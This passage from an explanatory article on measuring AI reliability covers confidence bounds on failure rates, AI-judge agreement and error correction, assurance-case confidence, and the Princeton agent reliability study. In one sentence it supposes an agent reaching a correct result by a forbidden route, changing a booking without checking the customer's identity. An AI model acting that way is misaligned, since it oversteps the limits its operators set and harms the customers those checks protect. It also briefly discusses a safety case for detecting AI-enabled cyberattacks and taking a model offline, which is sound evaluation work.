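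The upper bound on the failure rate must be below the limit, not just the estimate. In Zhao's example, the estimate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant under its 2.5% limit. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, but the results are also consistent with a higher one. A larger test could settle the question. Nine failures in 500 conversations and 27 in 1,500 both give an estimate of 1.8%, but the larger test lowers the upper bound from about 3.1% to just under 2.5%.

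### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that if the company applied the rule to many assistants with true failure rates of 2.5% or more, it would wrongly accept at most 5% of them. This is different from a 95% probability that a particular assistant is below the limit.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 assistants on the market fail seriously in 3% of conversations, and the other 100 in 1%. If each has to get through 119 conversations without a serious failure, about 24 of the worse ones and 30 of the better ones will pass. About 44% of the accepted assistants are therefore over the limit, even though the company followed the rule every time.

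A Bayesian credible bound does give a probability for the particular assistant tested, but the evaluator has to state how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, 118 conversations without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.5%. This is almost the same sample size as before, which may be one reason people confuse the two kinds of bound. But an evaluator who started from the market above would give the assistant only a 56% chance of being below the limit after 119 clean conversations. Evaluators who report a credible bound should therefore also report their starting assumption.

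### Results that are not independent

These sample sizes are calculated for results that are independent of one another. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials, because responses may share a customer, an incident or a retrieved document. For example, if the assistant misreads one customer's account, it may get every answer to that customer wrong.

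Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (responses per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

The correlation is 0 if knowing that one response failed doesn't help predict whether others in its cluster failed, and 1 if all the responses in a cluster succeed or fail together. Suppose the 2,000 responses come from 100 customers with 20 responses each, and the correlation is 0.15. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.15 = 3.85, so the 2,000 responses provide about as much evidence as 2,000/3.85, or 519, independent responses.

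Accounting for this correlation can reverse a decision. If the company applied the 2.5% limit to responses and 36 of the 2,000 were serious failures, treating the responses as independent would give a bound of about 2.4%, and the assistant would pass. With 519 effective responses, the bound would be about 3.1%, and it would fail. Collecting more responses from the same 100 customers would help only a little. At this correlation, any number of them would be equivalent to at most about 667 independent responses, so it would be better to test more customers.

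Benchmarks have the same problem when a tester runs each question several times. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation allows for clusters. A standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in a score. If it triples, the score is only as precise as one based on a ninth as many independent results.

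### What more tests cannot fix

Running more tests reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the assistant fails seriously in 4% of all conversations but in only 1% of those that start on the company's website. If a tester samples 10,000 website conversations and finds 100 serious failures, the upper bound on the failure rate will be about 1.2%. That bound is correct for website conversations but far below the 4% rate for the whole service.

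According to Executive Gov, the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy concerns a wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 450 of 500 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with no sampling error. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 2.6 percentage points either way, if the 500 questions are a random sample of the wider population.

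More tests of an old version of the service also can't show how a new version behaves. Even ten thousand tests of last month's version can't show whether a new filter on the assistant's output has caused new failures. Zhao suggests recording a review date and the changes that would require a new assessment, with lighter monitoring between assessments. The record should also identify the judge, because a new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

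### Reliability as a property of scores

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities and traits, has its own definition of reliability. It is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences, as opposed to measurement noise:

reliability = variance from real differences ÷ (variance from real differences + variance from noise)

Suppose a judge marks the billing assistant's replies out of ten. If real differences in quality contribute a variance of 4 and noise contributes 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If the same judge marks only good replies, the variance from real differences might fall to 1. Reliability would then drop to 0.50, even though the judge's marks are no noisier than before.

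Riezler and Hagmann apply this definition to a machine translation system. Reliability was 98.4% when they changed only the random starting point of training, and 88.4% when they also varied other training settings, such as the learning rate. The 98.4% means that almost all the variation in scores was between sentences, not that the translations were good or that the system rarely failed.

Validity is whether scores measure what the evaluator wants to measure. A judge that gives longer replies higher marks could be perfectly repeatable, so that its scores had a reliability of 1, but the scores would not validly measure whether the billing advice was correct. Work on AI judges does not always separate the two terms. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts validity as one of four components of a judge's "reliability", so a reader has to check whether "reliable" in a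 given paper means accurate or only consistent.

### Measuring agreement with a judge

Evaluators often check an AI judge by comparing it with a person. Suppose both decide whether 100 replies from the billing assistant are acceptable.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Person rejects | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 91 replies, but some agreement would occur by chance because both accept most of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

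kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.69. A judge that accepted every reply would agree with the person 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0. For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of people on its own grading task.

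Some AI judges do about as well as people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the kappa between AI judges and a consensus of five experts was 0.77 to 0.84 on three kinds of score, within the range of agreement among the experts.

But AI judges can also agree with each other and not with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three AI judges and three human annotators to assess legal reasoning. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The study concludes that the judges followed a pattern shared by the models rather than human judgement. This is plausible, but the human scores were a poor standard. The annotators agreed so little that even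 a judge that scored the true quality of every answer correctly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with their average score.

### When the judge makes mistakes

An agreement figure doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. The judge in the table wrongly rejects 2 of 80 good replies (2.5%) but accepts 7 of 20 bad ones (35%). A company trying to find bad replies needs to know the 35% rate.

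Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured both kinds of mistake by having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewording a few lines might remove many of the errors.

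Zhu also calculated KR-20, a common psychometric reliability coefficient. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so KR-20 can't be used to grade the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Only a comparison with known correct verdicts showed that the judge was too lenient.

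If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, they can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true share of good replies = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it rejects. The judge in the table has a sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.65. If it accepts 90% of a new batch, the estimated share of good replies is (0.90 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.975 + 0.65 − 1), or 88%.

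The AI judge's error rates are estimated from a limited number of human-labelled replies, so the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues simulated tests with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Even with the correction, an AI judge isn't always worth using. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, none of the seven judges was accurate enough to give a more precise result than the human labels alone.

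A correction can also do harm if the judge makes different mistakes with different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was scored by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. It scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used one correction for both models, a comparison put the less accurate model ahead, with an interval that seemed to rule out the opposite result. Evaluators therefore need human labels for each model they compare.

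Judge errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the judge in the table reads 1,000 conversations, 18 of which contain a serious failure. It will flag about 12 of the 18, along with about 25 good conversations. The company would count about 37 failures, roughly twice the true number, and miss about six real ones. Before anyone calculates a bound, staff should read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the others to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

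### Confidence in the argument

Even a correct bound supports only part of the case for using the assistant. Safety engineers set out the whole of it in an assurance case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes a definition from the standard ISO/IEC 15026, under which such an argument includes the evidence and explicit assumptions behind its main claim. For the billing assistant, the main claim might be that serious failures will affect fewer than 2.5% of customers' conversations. It would depend on at least four others:

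- The upper bound from the test is below 2.5%, and the true rate for the tested conversations is too.
- The test conversations represent the ones customers will have.
- The judging procedure finds serious failures.
- Customers will use the version that the company tested.

If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims and the doubts are independent, the assessor should be about 81% sure (0.95⁴) that all four are true. These percentages are degrees of belief, so the assessor can't take the first one directly from the 95% confidence bound, which doesn't give the probability that the claim is true.

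Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a larger problem, part of an argument that an advanced model would not create unacceptable cyber risk. The claim in this part is that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on taking at most one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut down the model.

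The calculation needed seven probabilities, for the evidence and for the assumptions that connect it to the claims. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gave an overall confidence of about 17%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and doesn't assume the probabilities are independent, gave 0%. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues consider that extremely difficult to achieve, and the full argument has many more parts.

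They also look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim. Until someone has dealt with a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, whatever its probability. One item on their checklist is a word that changes meaning partway through an argument. An assurance case would have this fault if "reliable" meant failure-free operation in its main claim and repeatable scores in its evidence.

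### Whether numbers help

In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) doubt that anyone can calculate such confidence dependably. They reviewed twelve proposed techniques and found that nine gave implausible results in some cases. Proponents had mostly offered a worked example with a sensible answer, which can't show that a technique works in general. Graydon and Holloway conclude that these techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

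Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can also do damage, as when managers relied on risk estimates before the Challenger disaster and discounted engineers' concerns. They treat confidence as a subjective probability and assign it only after checking the argument's logic and looking for defeaters.

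Barrett and colleagues used two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed earlier but no longer recommend for general use, because the methods produce very low figures and mostly ignore how the parts of an argument support each other. For example, suppose two checks would each find a certain fault 90% of the time. Multiplying the figures gives 81%, as if both checks had to succeed. But one success is enough, so the chance of finding the fault is 99% if the checks fail independently and 90% if they always fail together. The 99.3% requirement therefore results partly from the method and from an argument in which every part has to hold.

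Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that about 95% of the systems given 95% confidence turn out to be acceptable. Until someone collects evidence of that, the overall confidence figure is too weak to be the only basis for deciding whether to use a system.

The workload may be manageable. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that an argument with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours to assess, depending on the method. The estimate uses assumed times for each decision rather than times measured with real assessors, so the true figure could be quite different.

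Rough numbers can still help a company choose what to do next. Suppose an assessor of the billing assistant is 95% sure of three of the four claims but only 70% sure that the judging procedure finds serious failures. Overall confidence is then about 60%. Running enough extra conversations to raise confidence in the first claim to 99% would increase the overall figure to 63%. Checking the judge against human labels, if that raised confidence in the judging procedure to 90%, would increase it to 77%. The exact figures are debatable, but the company should clearly check the judge first.

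## Combining the results into one judgement

After a company tests its billing assistant for failures, its handling of changed wording and the quality of its confidence scores, it must make one decision based on several results. Averaging them into a single score simplifies that decision, but it lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. That makes sense only if strength in one property makes up for weakness in the other.

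### Two overall scores

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, score image classifiers from 0 to 1 on five properties:

- **Accuracy** on new images similar to the training data.
- **Robustness to distribution shift**, which is accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three kinds of shift.
- **Adversarial robustness**, which is the same ratio for images that an attacker has altered slightly.
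- **Calibration**, which is 1 minus twice the average expected calibration error (ECE). A classifier that is right half the time and always reports 100% confidence scores 0.
- **Detection of unfamiliar inputs**, such as satellite photographs given to a classifier of animals.

The "holistic reliability" score is a weighted average of the five scores. Corso and colleagues say the weights should depend on the application, but they use equal weights throughout. They also warn that averaging hides a model's strengths and weaknesses.

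Rabanser and colleagues designed their score for models that use tools and take actions. It is the plain average of three parts:

- **Consistency** gives equal weight to whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources, such as time and money.
- **Predictability** is 1 minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence.
- **Robustness** is the average of three accuracy ratios, for tool faults, changed data formats and reworded prompts.

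The combined score excludes accuracy and safety. The paper defines safety as 1 minus the product of the chance that the model breaks a rule and the average severity of the breaches. It reports safety separately, with a hard constraint that safety must not decline, because an average hides rare, severe failures.

This separation helps, but the safety score is itself an average. A model that breaks a rule at the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as a model that breaks a rule at the lowest severity (0.25) in 4% of tasks. A company that wants to rule out catastrophes therefore needs a list of severe breaches as well as the score.

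### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, where they used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors.

1. Each model attempted every task five times, at the least random setting where the provider offered one.
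2. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors.
3. The testing software injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into one in five calls to tools.
4. It also changed names and formats in the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".
5. After each task, the model rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.
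6. GPT-4o read the records, looked for broken rules and graded the severity of errors.

The fault test seems to have been milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success, before returning an error. The model would therefore receive an error on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

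### What the study found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives final scores for all 15 models, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Measurement | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Similar mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Similar order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
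| Similar use of resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Calibration (1 minus ECE) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought only small gains in overall reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Reliability rose less than accuracy partly because its scores started higher. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the oldest model in the study completed only 20.5% of the tasks but scored 0.70 for overall reliability. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 79.5% and 0.89 on the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 therefore closed about three-quarters of the older model's gap to a perfect score in accuracy and nearly two-thirds of the gap in reliability,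 a fairly small difference.

Reliability lags behind accuracy more clearly on GAIA. The least accurate model answered 12.9% of questions correctly and scored 0.69 for reliability, while GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and scored 0.79. Compared with the weaker model, GPT-5.5 closed 57% of the gap to perfect accuracy but only about a third of the gap to perfect reliability.

Calibration improved most. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a calibration score of 0.73, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.89 for the newer model. Discrimination also rose between these models, from 0.57 to 0.72, but progress on GAIA was uneven. The dashboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives a discrimination score of 0.57 for the most accurate model and 0.73 for the least accurate.

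Outcome consistency remained low. Correcting for chance agreement over only five runs would lower the range in the table to about 0.44 to 0.84. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

All 15 models were better at repeating the same mix of actions across runs than at repeating their order. The study interprets this as a weakness in planning. Some of the gap is inevitable, though, because runs with the same order of actions always have the same mix, but not vice versa.

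Twelve of the models scored at least 0.95 for robustness to tool faults, but only two did for robustness to rewording. This fits the study's conclusion that models handle technical failures better than casual phrasing. But if only about 2% of tool calls actually failed, the two tests were not equally hard, and the difference in robustness may be smaller than it appears.

### The limits of the study

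The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks models do in practice. They also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and passes it the results) for each benchmark, and another scaffold could produce a different pattern of scores. The safety results rely on GPT-4o's judgements, which are sometimes wrong. The researchers ran the models at their least random settings, which may make them look more consistent than they would be in use. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy.

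Faults in the scaffold can change a model's score. In the scaffold for GAIA, the Princeton team found that a missing component had made the model fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and that the model could find correct answers in a nearby file or on public websites. The team fixed these faults for the final version of the study and corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Figures from earlier versions are therefore not comparable with the final ones.

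The study doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, or any model released after 19 May 2026. It is evidence about progress up to May 2026, and the trend may have changed since.

### Whether the properties rise together

If the properties always rose together, a tester could measure one and infer the rest. Corso and colleagues looked for such links in more than 500 image classifiers, which identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images, or cancer in tissue samples. They grouped the models by training method and subtracted each group's average from its models' scores, so that the correlations would not just reflect differences between methods.

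Few pairs of properties were strongly correlated. Ten pairs, each measured on three tasks, gave 30 correlations. In 24 of them, one property accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other, and the highest figure was 37%. The main exception, which held on all three tasks, was that models more robust to distribution shift tended to be better calibrated.

Some methods improve several properties at once, and subtracting the group averages also removes this effect. Combining several models into an ensemble raised the overall score by about 0.12 on average and improved every property except the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Starting from a large pre-trained model raised the score by about 0.08. A developer can therefore often improve most of the properties together, even though a tester still can't infer one from another.

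Across the 15 models in the Princeton results, accuracy correlates strongly with overall reliability (0.92) and predictability (0.93), but less with consistency (0.54) and robustness (0.31). Accuracy alone may therefore not be enough to judge how consistent or robust a model is.

Predictability follows accuracy closely, partly because the Brier score depends on how often the model is right. Predictability also varies much more between models than consistency and robustness do, ranging from 0.43 to 0.84, so it largely determines the overall ranking. The correlation between consistency and robustness is just 0.17. All of these figures are rough because they come from only 15 models.

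### Whether better scores mean better performance

Most of the training changes that Corso and colleagues tried improved one measured property and had little effect on the others. Performance in real use is another property, and often nobody can measure it before release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that funded the work, warns that a developer could therefore improve every score on a list without changing real performance.

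This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that real performance stays the same when scores improve, because the study did not measure real use. The warning applies most when a test only approximates real conditions. For example, Corso and colleagues found that accuracy under one kind of distribution shift predicted accuracy under another rather weakly. The warning applies much less when the test cases are a random sample of real demands, since the test then measures performance in use directly.

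CSET's summary also differs from the paper on calibration. The summary reports that training on extra, slightly edited images did not clearly improve it, but the paper reports that the two ordinary methods of this kind improved calibration more than any other property. Properties may therefore be somewhat more closely linked than the summary suggests. CSET does note that pre-training was an exception and improved most of the measured properties.

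CSET argues that regulators should decide which properties matter for each use and how to test them, rather than look for a single test of reliability.

### Whether enough capability makes separate tests redundant

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. A model that is always right is always consistent, and it can correctly report complete confidence every time. They reply that this argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

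The objection is correct about outcomes. If a model answered every relevant input correctly on every run, even when inputs were reworded or tools malfunctioned, its outcomes would be consistent and robust. But it could still report 60% confidence in its answers, or take ten times longer on some runs than on others. It could also reach the correct result by a forbidden route, such as changing a booking without first checking the customer's identity.

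For outcome consistency, the objection also becomes stronger before accuracy reaches 100%. If a model's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so it is worth measuring. At 98% accuracy, it must be at least 0.92, so a separate consistency score adds little on a test where the model gets almost everything right.

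But no finite test can show that a model is right on every relevant input. Even if a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen disputes without a failure, a company that uses it for a million conversations a day could still have up to about 3,000 failures daily. A perfect benchmark score also gives no evidence about types of input the benchmark leaves out, such as messages in two languages. The reply by Rabanser and colleagues is therefore convincing for models in use today, and models will still need testing under different conditions even if benchmark accuracy reaches 100%.

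### Equal averages and different decisions

Suppose two versions of the billing assistant get these scores, and that consistency here refers only to outcomes:

| | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Version B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Version A mostly succeeds or fails on the same disputes each time. If it fails on recognisable kinds of dispute, such as those over roaming fees, the company can send those to staff and let the assistant handle the rest. The company should not use version A's confidence scores to decide which disputes to send, because a predictability of 0.6 means a Brier score of 0.4. A model that always reported 50% confidence would do better, with 0.25.

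Version B may settle a dispute correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so sorting disputes by kind would work less well. Its confidence scores look more useful, and the company could let it act when its confidence is high and have staff take over when its confidence is low. Before doing this, the company should check discrimination separately, because a model that is right 89% of the time and always reports 89% confidence also scores about 0.9 on predictability.

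A company with staff on call might choose version B, while one that needs the same job done unattended every night would probably prefer version A. The average doesn't show which version suits which company, or whether either is accurate enough to use. On GAIA, for example, three models with accuracies of 76.2%, 54.7% and 25.7% all have an overall reliability of 0.82.

### Setting minimum levels

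An evaluator can set a minimum level for each property instead of averaging the scores, so that a high score on one property can't compensate for a failure on another. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum levels of consistency and predictability before it moves a customer-service system from a trial to full use. A system that writes code might need stricter limits on destructive actions, such as deleting files.

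The levels should depend on how much the system does without supervision. Princeton's *Key Findings* contrasts coding assistants, whose work people review, with systems that act alone. A 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be acceptable for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone. Some properties don't matter for some uses. For example, a brainstorming tool doesn't need consistency, because it should give different answers each time.

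Neither study gives numerical minimums. Corso and colleagues explain that acceptable levels vary too much between settings. Aviation rules can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while medicine accepts much higher rates when the alternative is also risky. A company therefore has to work out its own minimums from the harm each kind of failure would do. It should write them down before testing, or it may be tempted to lower a minimum the system has just missed.

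A report on the billing assistant could start with the model's version, instructions and tools, the source of the test disputes, the judge, and the changes that would require a new test. It could then give the results in a table like this one. All the numbers are invented, and the bounds are one-sided 95% confidence bounds.

| Property | Minimum level | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | Upper bound below 2.5% of conversations | 12 in 1,000 (bound 1.9%) | Yes |
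| Consistency | At least 95% of disputes get the same decision in all five runs | 196 of 200 (lower bound 95.4%) | Yes |
| Robustness to wording | Fewer than 1% of correct decisions become wrong | 3 of 940 (bound 0.8%) | Yes |
| Robustness to tool faults | Accuracy falls by no more than five points | Fall of 2.0 points (bound 2.9) | Yes |
| Prediction confidence | The least certain 10% of cases contain at least half of all errors | 18 of 60 errors | No |
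| Severe harm | No disclosure of another customer's account details | 0 in 1,000 (bound 0.3%) | Yes |

The table shows that the company should not rely on confidence scores to choose which cases staff check, even though an average of these results would probably look good. Checking the least certain 10% would catch only 30% of the errors. The company could instead send staff the kinds of dispute that the assistant most often gets wrong. It would then need to test the new arrangement, because the assistant would be handling a different set of disputes alone.

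The last row needs a safeguard as well as a test. The true rate of privacy breaches could be just under the 0.3% bound, which would probably be too high. Software that gives the assistant access only to the current customer's account would reduce the risk far more than another 1,000 tests.

Minimum levels can rule out a good system, because it may fail one of several tests by chance. A system with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests will pass all six only about 26% of the time. The company can reduce this risk by running larger tests and setting minimums only for properties that would change its decision.
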